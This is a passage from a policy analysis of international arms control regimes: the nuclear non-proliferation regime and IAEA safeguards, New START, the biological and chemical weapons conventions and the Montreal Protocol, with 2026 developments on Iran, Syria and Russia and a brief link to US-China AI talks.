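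The controls can slow Chinese developers, and supporters can argue that a longer American lead leaves more time for safety work. That works only if American companies use the time that way, and Trump treats the race with China as a reason not to slow down. The controls also make cooperation harder. Wang said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the threats to the thaw in relations. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could build trust.

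Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Unresolved tariff issues will compete for their attention, and the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reported. Progress on AI is therefore more likely in the leaders' own meeting than in the G20 declaration. The two leaders could start by publishing the same text of their military understanding and naming the office in each country that will answer the incident channel.

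## How the nuclear regime works and how well it has worked

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, like the Moscow-Washington hotline, leaves each side free to build what it wants. Under the nuclear regime, by contrast, about 185 countries have given up nuclear weapons by treaty, and IAEA inspectors track their nuclear material. Governments adopted this arrangement only after a far more radical plan had failed.

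### The plan of 1946

A few months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government had promised to seek international control of atomic energy but had no plan. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to write one. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and they included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They wrote what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report in a little over seven weeks.

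In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues started from their government's view that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. They expected inspections to fail as a way of enforcing a promise by every country not to make bombs, and Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope. Producing nuclear power and making a bomb involve most of the same steps. Both start with uranium ore, and a plant that enriches uranium can serve either purpose. An inspector in a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended, and a government could seize the plant at any time.

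The consultants therefore wanted to put the dangerous activities under international control. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Atomic Development Authority would own and control all uranium and thorium mining. It would also oversee research and production plants, license peaceful uses and look for secret weapons programmes. Countries and companies would be free to do as much of the other work as possible. Cheating would have been easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine would have been a violation and nobody would have had to prove what it was for.

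The United States would have handed over its knowledge and plants in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosures could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The committee did not say when the United States would stop making bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons and only then work out how to ensure compliance, the reverse of Baruch's order. He also refused to give up the veto.

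Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. Each side proposed a sequence of steps that required the other to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

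In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that he did not reject inspection outright. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that the country seemed to oppose verification altogether. But Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his own weapons too. If Gromyko was right, better drafting would not have saved the plan, although the clause on the veto gave Stalin a good reason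 to refuse it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a more modest system, in which countries would control their own nuclear plants and international inspectors would check them. A former adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that this proposal was very similar to the treaty governments adopted two decades later.

### The bargain of 1968

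The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. Unlike the Authority that Baruch proposed, it owns no mines or power stations.

By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons. Although the Americans and Soviets disagreed on most issues, neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to acquire them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

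| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons may not pass them to anyone or help other states make them |
| II | All other parties may not make or acquire them |
| III | Those other parties must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and exporters must insist on safeguards |
| IV | Every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy |
| VI | Every party must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
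| IX | A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 |
| X | A party may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

The bargain is unequal. Five states keep their nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, while the rest give up such weapons at once. In return, the rest get access to nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not arming either. Many states thought the assurance alone was enough reason to join.

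Article IV also leaves open the problem that worried the consultants of 1946. A country may enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as inspectors can account for the material. It could legally come within a few months of a bomb and then withdraw under Article X. India, Israel and Pakistan avoided the treaty's obligations by never joining.

### How inspectors count plutonium

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, they work in five steps.

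1. **Declaration.** The state lists all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it, so that inspectors know where material could leave.
2. **Accounting.** The plant's operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock. The state sends the figures to the IAEA, which can compare a reported import with the exporter's records.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal containers that nobody should open and point cameras at places such as the ponds where spent fuel cools. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but the inspectors then have to measure the material again.
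4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with what is in the plant. They count items, weigh a random selection and send samples to a laboratory.
5. **Reporting.** IAEA staff draw a conclusion about each state every year. If they cannot resolve a problem, the Director General takes it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

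The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that this is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity.

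The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets out the amounts and how quickly inspectors should aim to detect a loss. The time depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
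| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals guide inspectors' planning. The IAEA's advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

At a large plant, accounting alone cannot meet them. Take a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year, roughly what Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to do. At the end of the year the accountants work out the material unaccounted for:

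*opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had stolen anything, the difference between the recorded and measured plutonium would be zero. But plutonium arrives dissolved in acid, some of it sticks to pipes, and instruments have errors. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at such plants, so in an ordinary year the books here could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

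The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They must then ignore any gap below about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, it must be another 1.64 standard deviations larger, about 263 kg in total, or 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would have about a 6% chance of raising the alarm, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm.

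Accounting for the material every month reduces the uncertainty to under 7 kg, on a monthly throughput of 667 kg, so inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg. But that is still almost three significant quantities, and an instrument that reads slightly low every month can hide a slow theft.

Plutonium has gone unaccounted for without any theft. In January 2003 Japanese officials reported that a smaller plant at Tokai was 206 kg short after 25 years. They later cut the figure to 59 kg by recalculating how much plutonium had gone into waste or decayed.

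At such plants the IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with inspectors, who can be present around the clock, with their own instruments on the tanks and cameras on the exits. This makes it hard to remove plutonium even when the loss might not show up in the accounts. Critics reply that this gives too little warning if a country expels the inspectors, because separated plutonium could be made into a weapon within weeks. They would prefer to have fewer such plants. Power reactors that run on low-enriched uranium are much easier to safeguard, because inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

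### What Iraq hid

A worse problem is nuclear material that a state never declares. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at the same site. The accounts for the declared material had contained little sign of it.

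Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement between a state and the IAEA. A state that signs must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines and exports of special equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings at a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces for particles that may show uranium was enriched there years earlier. They still cannot search a country at will, but a state with a secret programme now has to keep it out of many more records.

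The Protocol is voluntary, even for parties to the NPT. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021, up by around a third from a decade earlier. The agency can reduce routine inspections in countries where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared material. Hiroshima for Peace reports that it did so in 69 states at the end of 2021. Some regions also have their own inspectors. Argentina and Brazil, which both had suspicious nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, inspect each other through a joint agency.

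The countries with nuclear weapons accept much more limited safeguards than other countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, each of the five in the NPT places only selected facilities under safeguards and can withdraw material from them under the terms of its agreement. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA checks only particular facilities and materials. The IAEA therefore has no overview of the countries whose plutonium is most likely to be in weapons.

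### Controls on suppliers

A country that wants a secret enrichment plant usually has to buy some of the parts abroad. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

The group keeps two lists. One covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel, which members export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The other covers dual-use goods, such as high-strength metals and precision machine tools, which have civilian uses but could also be used to build an enrichment plant. The group added this second list in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought such goods.

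These guidelines are soft law that members write into their own export rules. A common list makes it harder for exporters to undercut each other by asking for fewer assurances. However, the group makes exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from its main condition, although India had not joined the NPT. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network also evaded the controls for years by using middlemen and workshops in several countries, which led to Resolution 1540. Supplier controls have mostly given inspectors and diplomats more time, by making programmes slower and more expensive.

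### Limits on arsenals

Almost all the treaties that limit existing arsenals have been between Washington and Moscow. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side. A 1987 treaty abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and let inspectors watch their destruction. The 1991 START treaty made deep cuts in long-range weapons.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. They exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or destroyed weapons, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Treaties between the two sides mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers because satellites can see them. Since 1972 the two sides had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. No treaty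 has limited the warheads in storage, which are small and easy to hide.

The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. The treaties explain only part of the decline. The Cold War ended, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The treaties also gave each side information about the other's forces, so it could plan its own without assuming the worst.

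### The five elements applied

| Element | NPT with IAEA safeguards | New START, 2011–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Most parties may not make or acquire nuclear weapons; all must negotiate on disarmament | At most 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each |
| Thing controlled | Plutonium, uranium and the plants that process them | Long-range missiles, their launchers, bombers and deployed warheads |
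| Verification | Accounts, seals, cameras and inspections, with wider access under the Additional Protocol | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| Consequence of a breach | Report to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions | The other side may suspend its own duties or withdraw |
| Who is bound | Nearly every state, but not India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea | The United States and Russia, but not China |

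The regime's greatest strength is that it controls plutonium and enriched uranium. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. Both are rare and expensive to produce, and inspectors can weigh them and identify them by their radiation.

The nuclear regime is weakest at punishing violations. The IAEA can stop helping a state that breaks the rules, but it cannot fine the state or impose trade sanctions. The Security Council can impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them. The five permanent members are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, so the Council is very unlikely to punish one of them for neglecting disarmament. Article VI of the treaty requires negotiations on disarmament in good faith, but it sets no test of good faith that an inspector could apply.

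### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five recognised by the NPT, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. This comparison is weaker evidence that the regime works than it looks, though it is the evidence usually given, and individual cases are more informative. Kennedy was giving a warning, and forecasts of the time counted countries that could build a bomb, many of which never wanted one.

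South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the NPT. It dismantled them around 1990, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993. Its government had political reasons to disarm. The war in Angola, where its troops had fought, was winding down, apartheid was ending, and the country wanted to escape isolation. The treaty did not cause the decision, but it gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed. IAEA inspectors went through years of operating records to check that the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

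The regime failed in North Korea even though inspectors did their job. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They worked out from samples that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two waste sites that could have settled the matter, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years. After the deal broke down, North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Council's sanctions came too late to stop it, and China had little wish to see its neighbour collapse.

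Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council's sanctions helped bring about a 2015 agreement in which Iran limited enrichment and accepted closer inspection. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the agreement failed after President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits.

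### Whether the treaty made the difference

States that don't want nuclear weapons find it easy to sign a treaty against them, so simply comparing members with non-members makes any treaty look effective. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) found that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide.

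Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared similarly willing states that had and had not ratified the NPT. The states that had ratified it were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the weapons' spread.

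This is probably the best statistical evidence for the treaty, but a government's willingness to join treaties is not the same as its desire for a bomb, which nobody can measure directly. Also, only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying two or three can change a result. Bell tested many of the proposed causes of proliferation with stricter methods in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), and few explained the pattern well.

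Other scholars give more weight to the great powers. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the regime succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries, including their own allies, from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account, since both had nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s, depended on the United States for protection, and gave way to American pressure.

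These explanations overlap. American officials could press Taiwan more easily because it had already promised not to build a bomb and inspectors were looking at its reactors. Without inspections, governments would also learn about many programmes later, and so start applying pressure later. The treaty seems to have helped most with countries that were undecided or dependent on a great power. It did much less to restrain governments like North Korea's, which thought they needed a bomb to survive.

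### The regime in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. After the treaty expired, the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). By late September, when that period was over, the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

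On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals.

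Trump wants China in the next treaty. China has more than 600 warheads and is building more, and the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal limit would either let China expand its arsenal several times over or force the United States and Russia to make very deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt, and that this would be hard for him.

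The NPT's members review the treaty every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. One important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted that the text criticize Iran, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks on disarmament.

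The failure does not change any state's legal duties, and the NPT has survived failed conferences before. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, saw strong support for the treaty in speeches but weak follow-through (*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). His complaint has some force because the treaties limiting nuclear arsenals, which were the nuclear powers' best evidence that they took Article VI seriously, have lapsed.

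Iran is the more urgent case. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in later. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That war ended with a memorandum in June, but talks on a nuclear agreement have stalled.

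The bombs destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. But Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or told them what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

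The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the agency has noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran is thought to store enriched uranium.

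In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Both have a veto on the Council, so it will probably do nothing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2006, by contrast, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused.

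Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reverses cause and effect (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran offers to resume inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The four Western powers on the Board answer that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. They have the better legal case, since an attack does not release a state from its safeguards agreement. But Najafi has a point about incentives, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants even though Iran had let inspectors into them. Another government might conclude that declaring a plant helps an enemy find it.

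Supporters of the strikes can reply that diplomacy had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium close to weapons grade, and that the bombs set its programme back. But the strikes also left the IAEA knowing less about the programme. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian MPs debated leaving the NPT on 13 November. Under Article X, Iran would have to give only three months' notice. Once it left, inspectors would lose their main legal right to look for the missing uranium.

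## Controls on biological and chemical weapons and on ozone-destroying chemicals

Governments banned biological weapons without any inspections, banned chemical weapons and sent inspectors, and phased out ozone-destroying chemicals with the help of trade rules and funding. The IAEA knows roughly how much enriched uranium it is looking for in Iran, but such a figure would mean little for a biological weapon, because a vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. Biologists have also held back from some experiments before any law required it.

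### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It now binds 189 countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). These countries promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, so an anthrax culture is legal for vaccine research but illegal for weapons. This lets the ban cover organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But anyone checking compliance has to judge what a laboratory is for, and the convention gives nobody that job. A country that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

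This looked acceptable at the time because no great power seemed to need biological weapons, so states gave up little by signing a ban. The United States had given up its own in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little use in war, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, then expanded its programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian drug organisation, to work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The United States suspected the truth but could not demand access to the site. Researchers did not map the victims' movements until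 the 1990s, when they found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit, but the visits ended within a few years, before outsiders had seen the main military laboratories. Ken Alibek, another defector, said Soviet scientists had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

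### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, and a new organisation would have visited these sites and investigated suspicious events.

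On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and told the other negotiators that redrafting could not fix it. His main objections were that visits would not catch cheats and could expose both American defences against biological attack and drug companies' trade secrets. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted to end. That December it tried to shut down the negotiations, and the review conference was suspended for a year.

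Mahley's first reason was the strongest. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and workers can clean it before a visitor arrives. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits could still make cheating harder, because a government would have to keep a false story consistent across staff, records and equipment. The second reason became awkward in September 2001, when *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test model of a germ bomb. The American government considered this work defensive, but other countries had no way to check, which was one argument for a protocol.

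The subject returned only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on seven topics (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of a draft report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

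The talks are further from verification than that figure suggests, because the passages on verification set out only what further discussions might cover. The main practical results would be two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries with the peaceful uses of biology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

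The group's last scheduled session began in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days left. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Inspectors in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and requires its 193 members to destroy any they have. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*.

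Like the biological weapons ban, the chemical weapons ban depends on purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people. The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what companies must declare and where inspectors look.

| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Very few | A country may hold one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and medicine |
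| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as inks and dyes | Declarations and inspections; no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry, such as plastics | Declarations by larger plants; non-members that buy must certify the use |

Members can change the lists. In 2019, after an attack in England the year before, they made their first additions to Schedule 1, including the novichok nerve agents.

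The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspects plants to check them against what their governments have declared. In 2025 it inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of the sites, 130 made chemicals on none of the three lists but still had to declare their production. The director-general warned that travel costs and poor security might keep inspectors from completing the inspections planned for 2026.

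The convention also provides for inspection on challenge, which could in principle uncover a secret site like those the IAEA missed in Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out how it works:

1. Any member may request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and must give the evidence behind its suspicion.
2. The director-general checks the request and informs the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
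3. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
4. The accused government has to give access. It may cover up secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
5. The inspectors report what they found and how well the government cooperated, and the Council decides whether there was a breach.

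No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. The United States accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but did not request an inspection.

### Stockpiles destroyed, weapons still in use

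On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American chemical weapons stockpile. This completed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 72,304 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Inspectors monitored the destruction throughout. The original deadline was 2007, and most of the delay came from the difficulty of destroying nerve agents safely.

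President Bashar al-Assad brought Syria into the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile he declared, but he went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). UN and OPCW investigators concluded that his forces had used sarin and chlorine-filled barrel bombs in attacks that killed or injured thousands (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Chlorine is hard to control because water treatment plants need it.

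Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its Syrian ally, so the OPCW's members acted on their own. In 2018 they authorized its staff to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty for any member, according to Newsday. The suspension had no visible effect on Assad. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in.

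Syria's declarations had left out a great deal. Over 100 further sites may have been part of its chemical weapons programme, and by March 2026 inspectors had resolved only 7 of 26 open questions about it. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Even a willing government can lose track of such weapons. When inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, Syrian officials told them the cylinders had reportedly gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria regained its vote at the OPCW on 9 July 2026, according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

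Russia is a harder case because it is a great power. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with novichok, and a British woman later died from it. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026), the five governments blamed the Russian state for that attack and for two poisonings of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They concluded that the second, which killed him in prison in 2024, involved epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs. They also doubted that Russia had destroyed all its chemical weapons. Russia denies the accusations.

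OPCW experts have confirmed the riot-control agent CS in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. The convention forbids using it as a method of warfare. Ukraine counts more than 12,500 incidents with Russian chemical munitions, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons watchdog says banned gas found in Ukraine samples* (2024) noted that the OPCW's experts did not try to establish where the chemical came from. The OPCW's power to identify perpetrators covers only Syria, and its members would have to extend it case by case. Russia has faced political consequences, failing in November 2026 to win a seat on the Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, but it remains a full member.

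The convention thus worked well for states that had decided to give up their stockpiles, and it gave them confidence that the others were doing the same. It did much less to stop leaders who still wanted to use chemical weapons.

### Phasing out a product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers commercial products, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause of this loss.

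Each country has a ceiling on its consumption, which the protocol defines as

*production + imports − exports*

Within each group of chemicals, officials weight each tonne by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. A government can therefore choose which uses to give up first.

The protocol originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Three features made it stronger.

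Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could not take over the business that members were giving up. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992, apparently in part for this reason.

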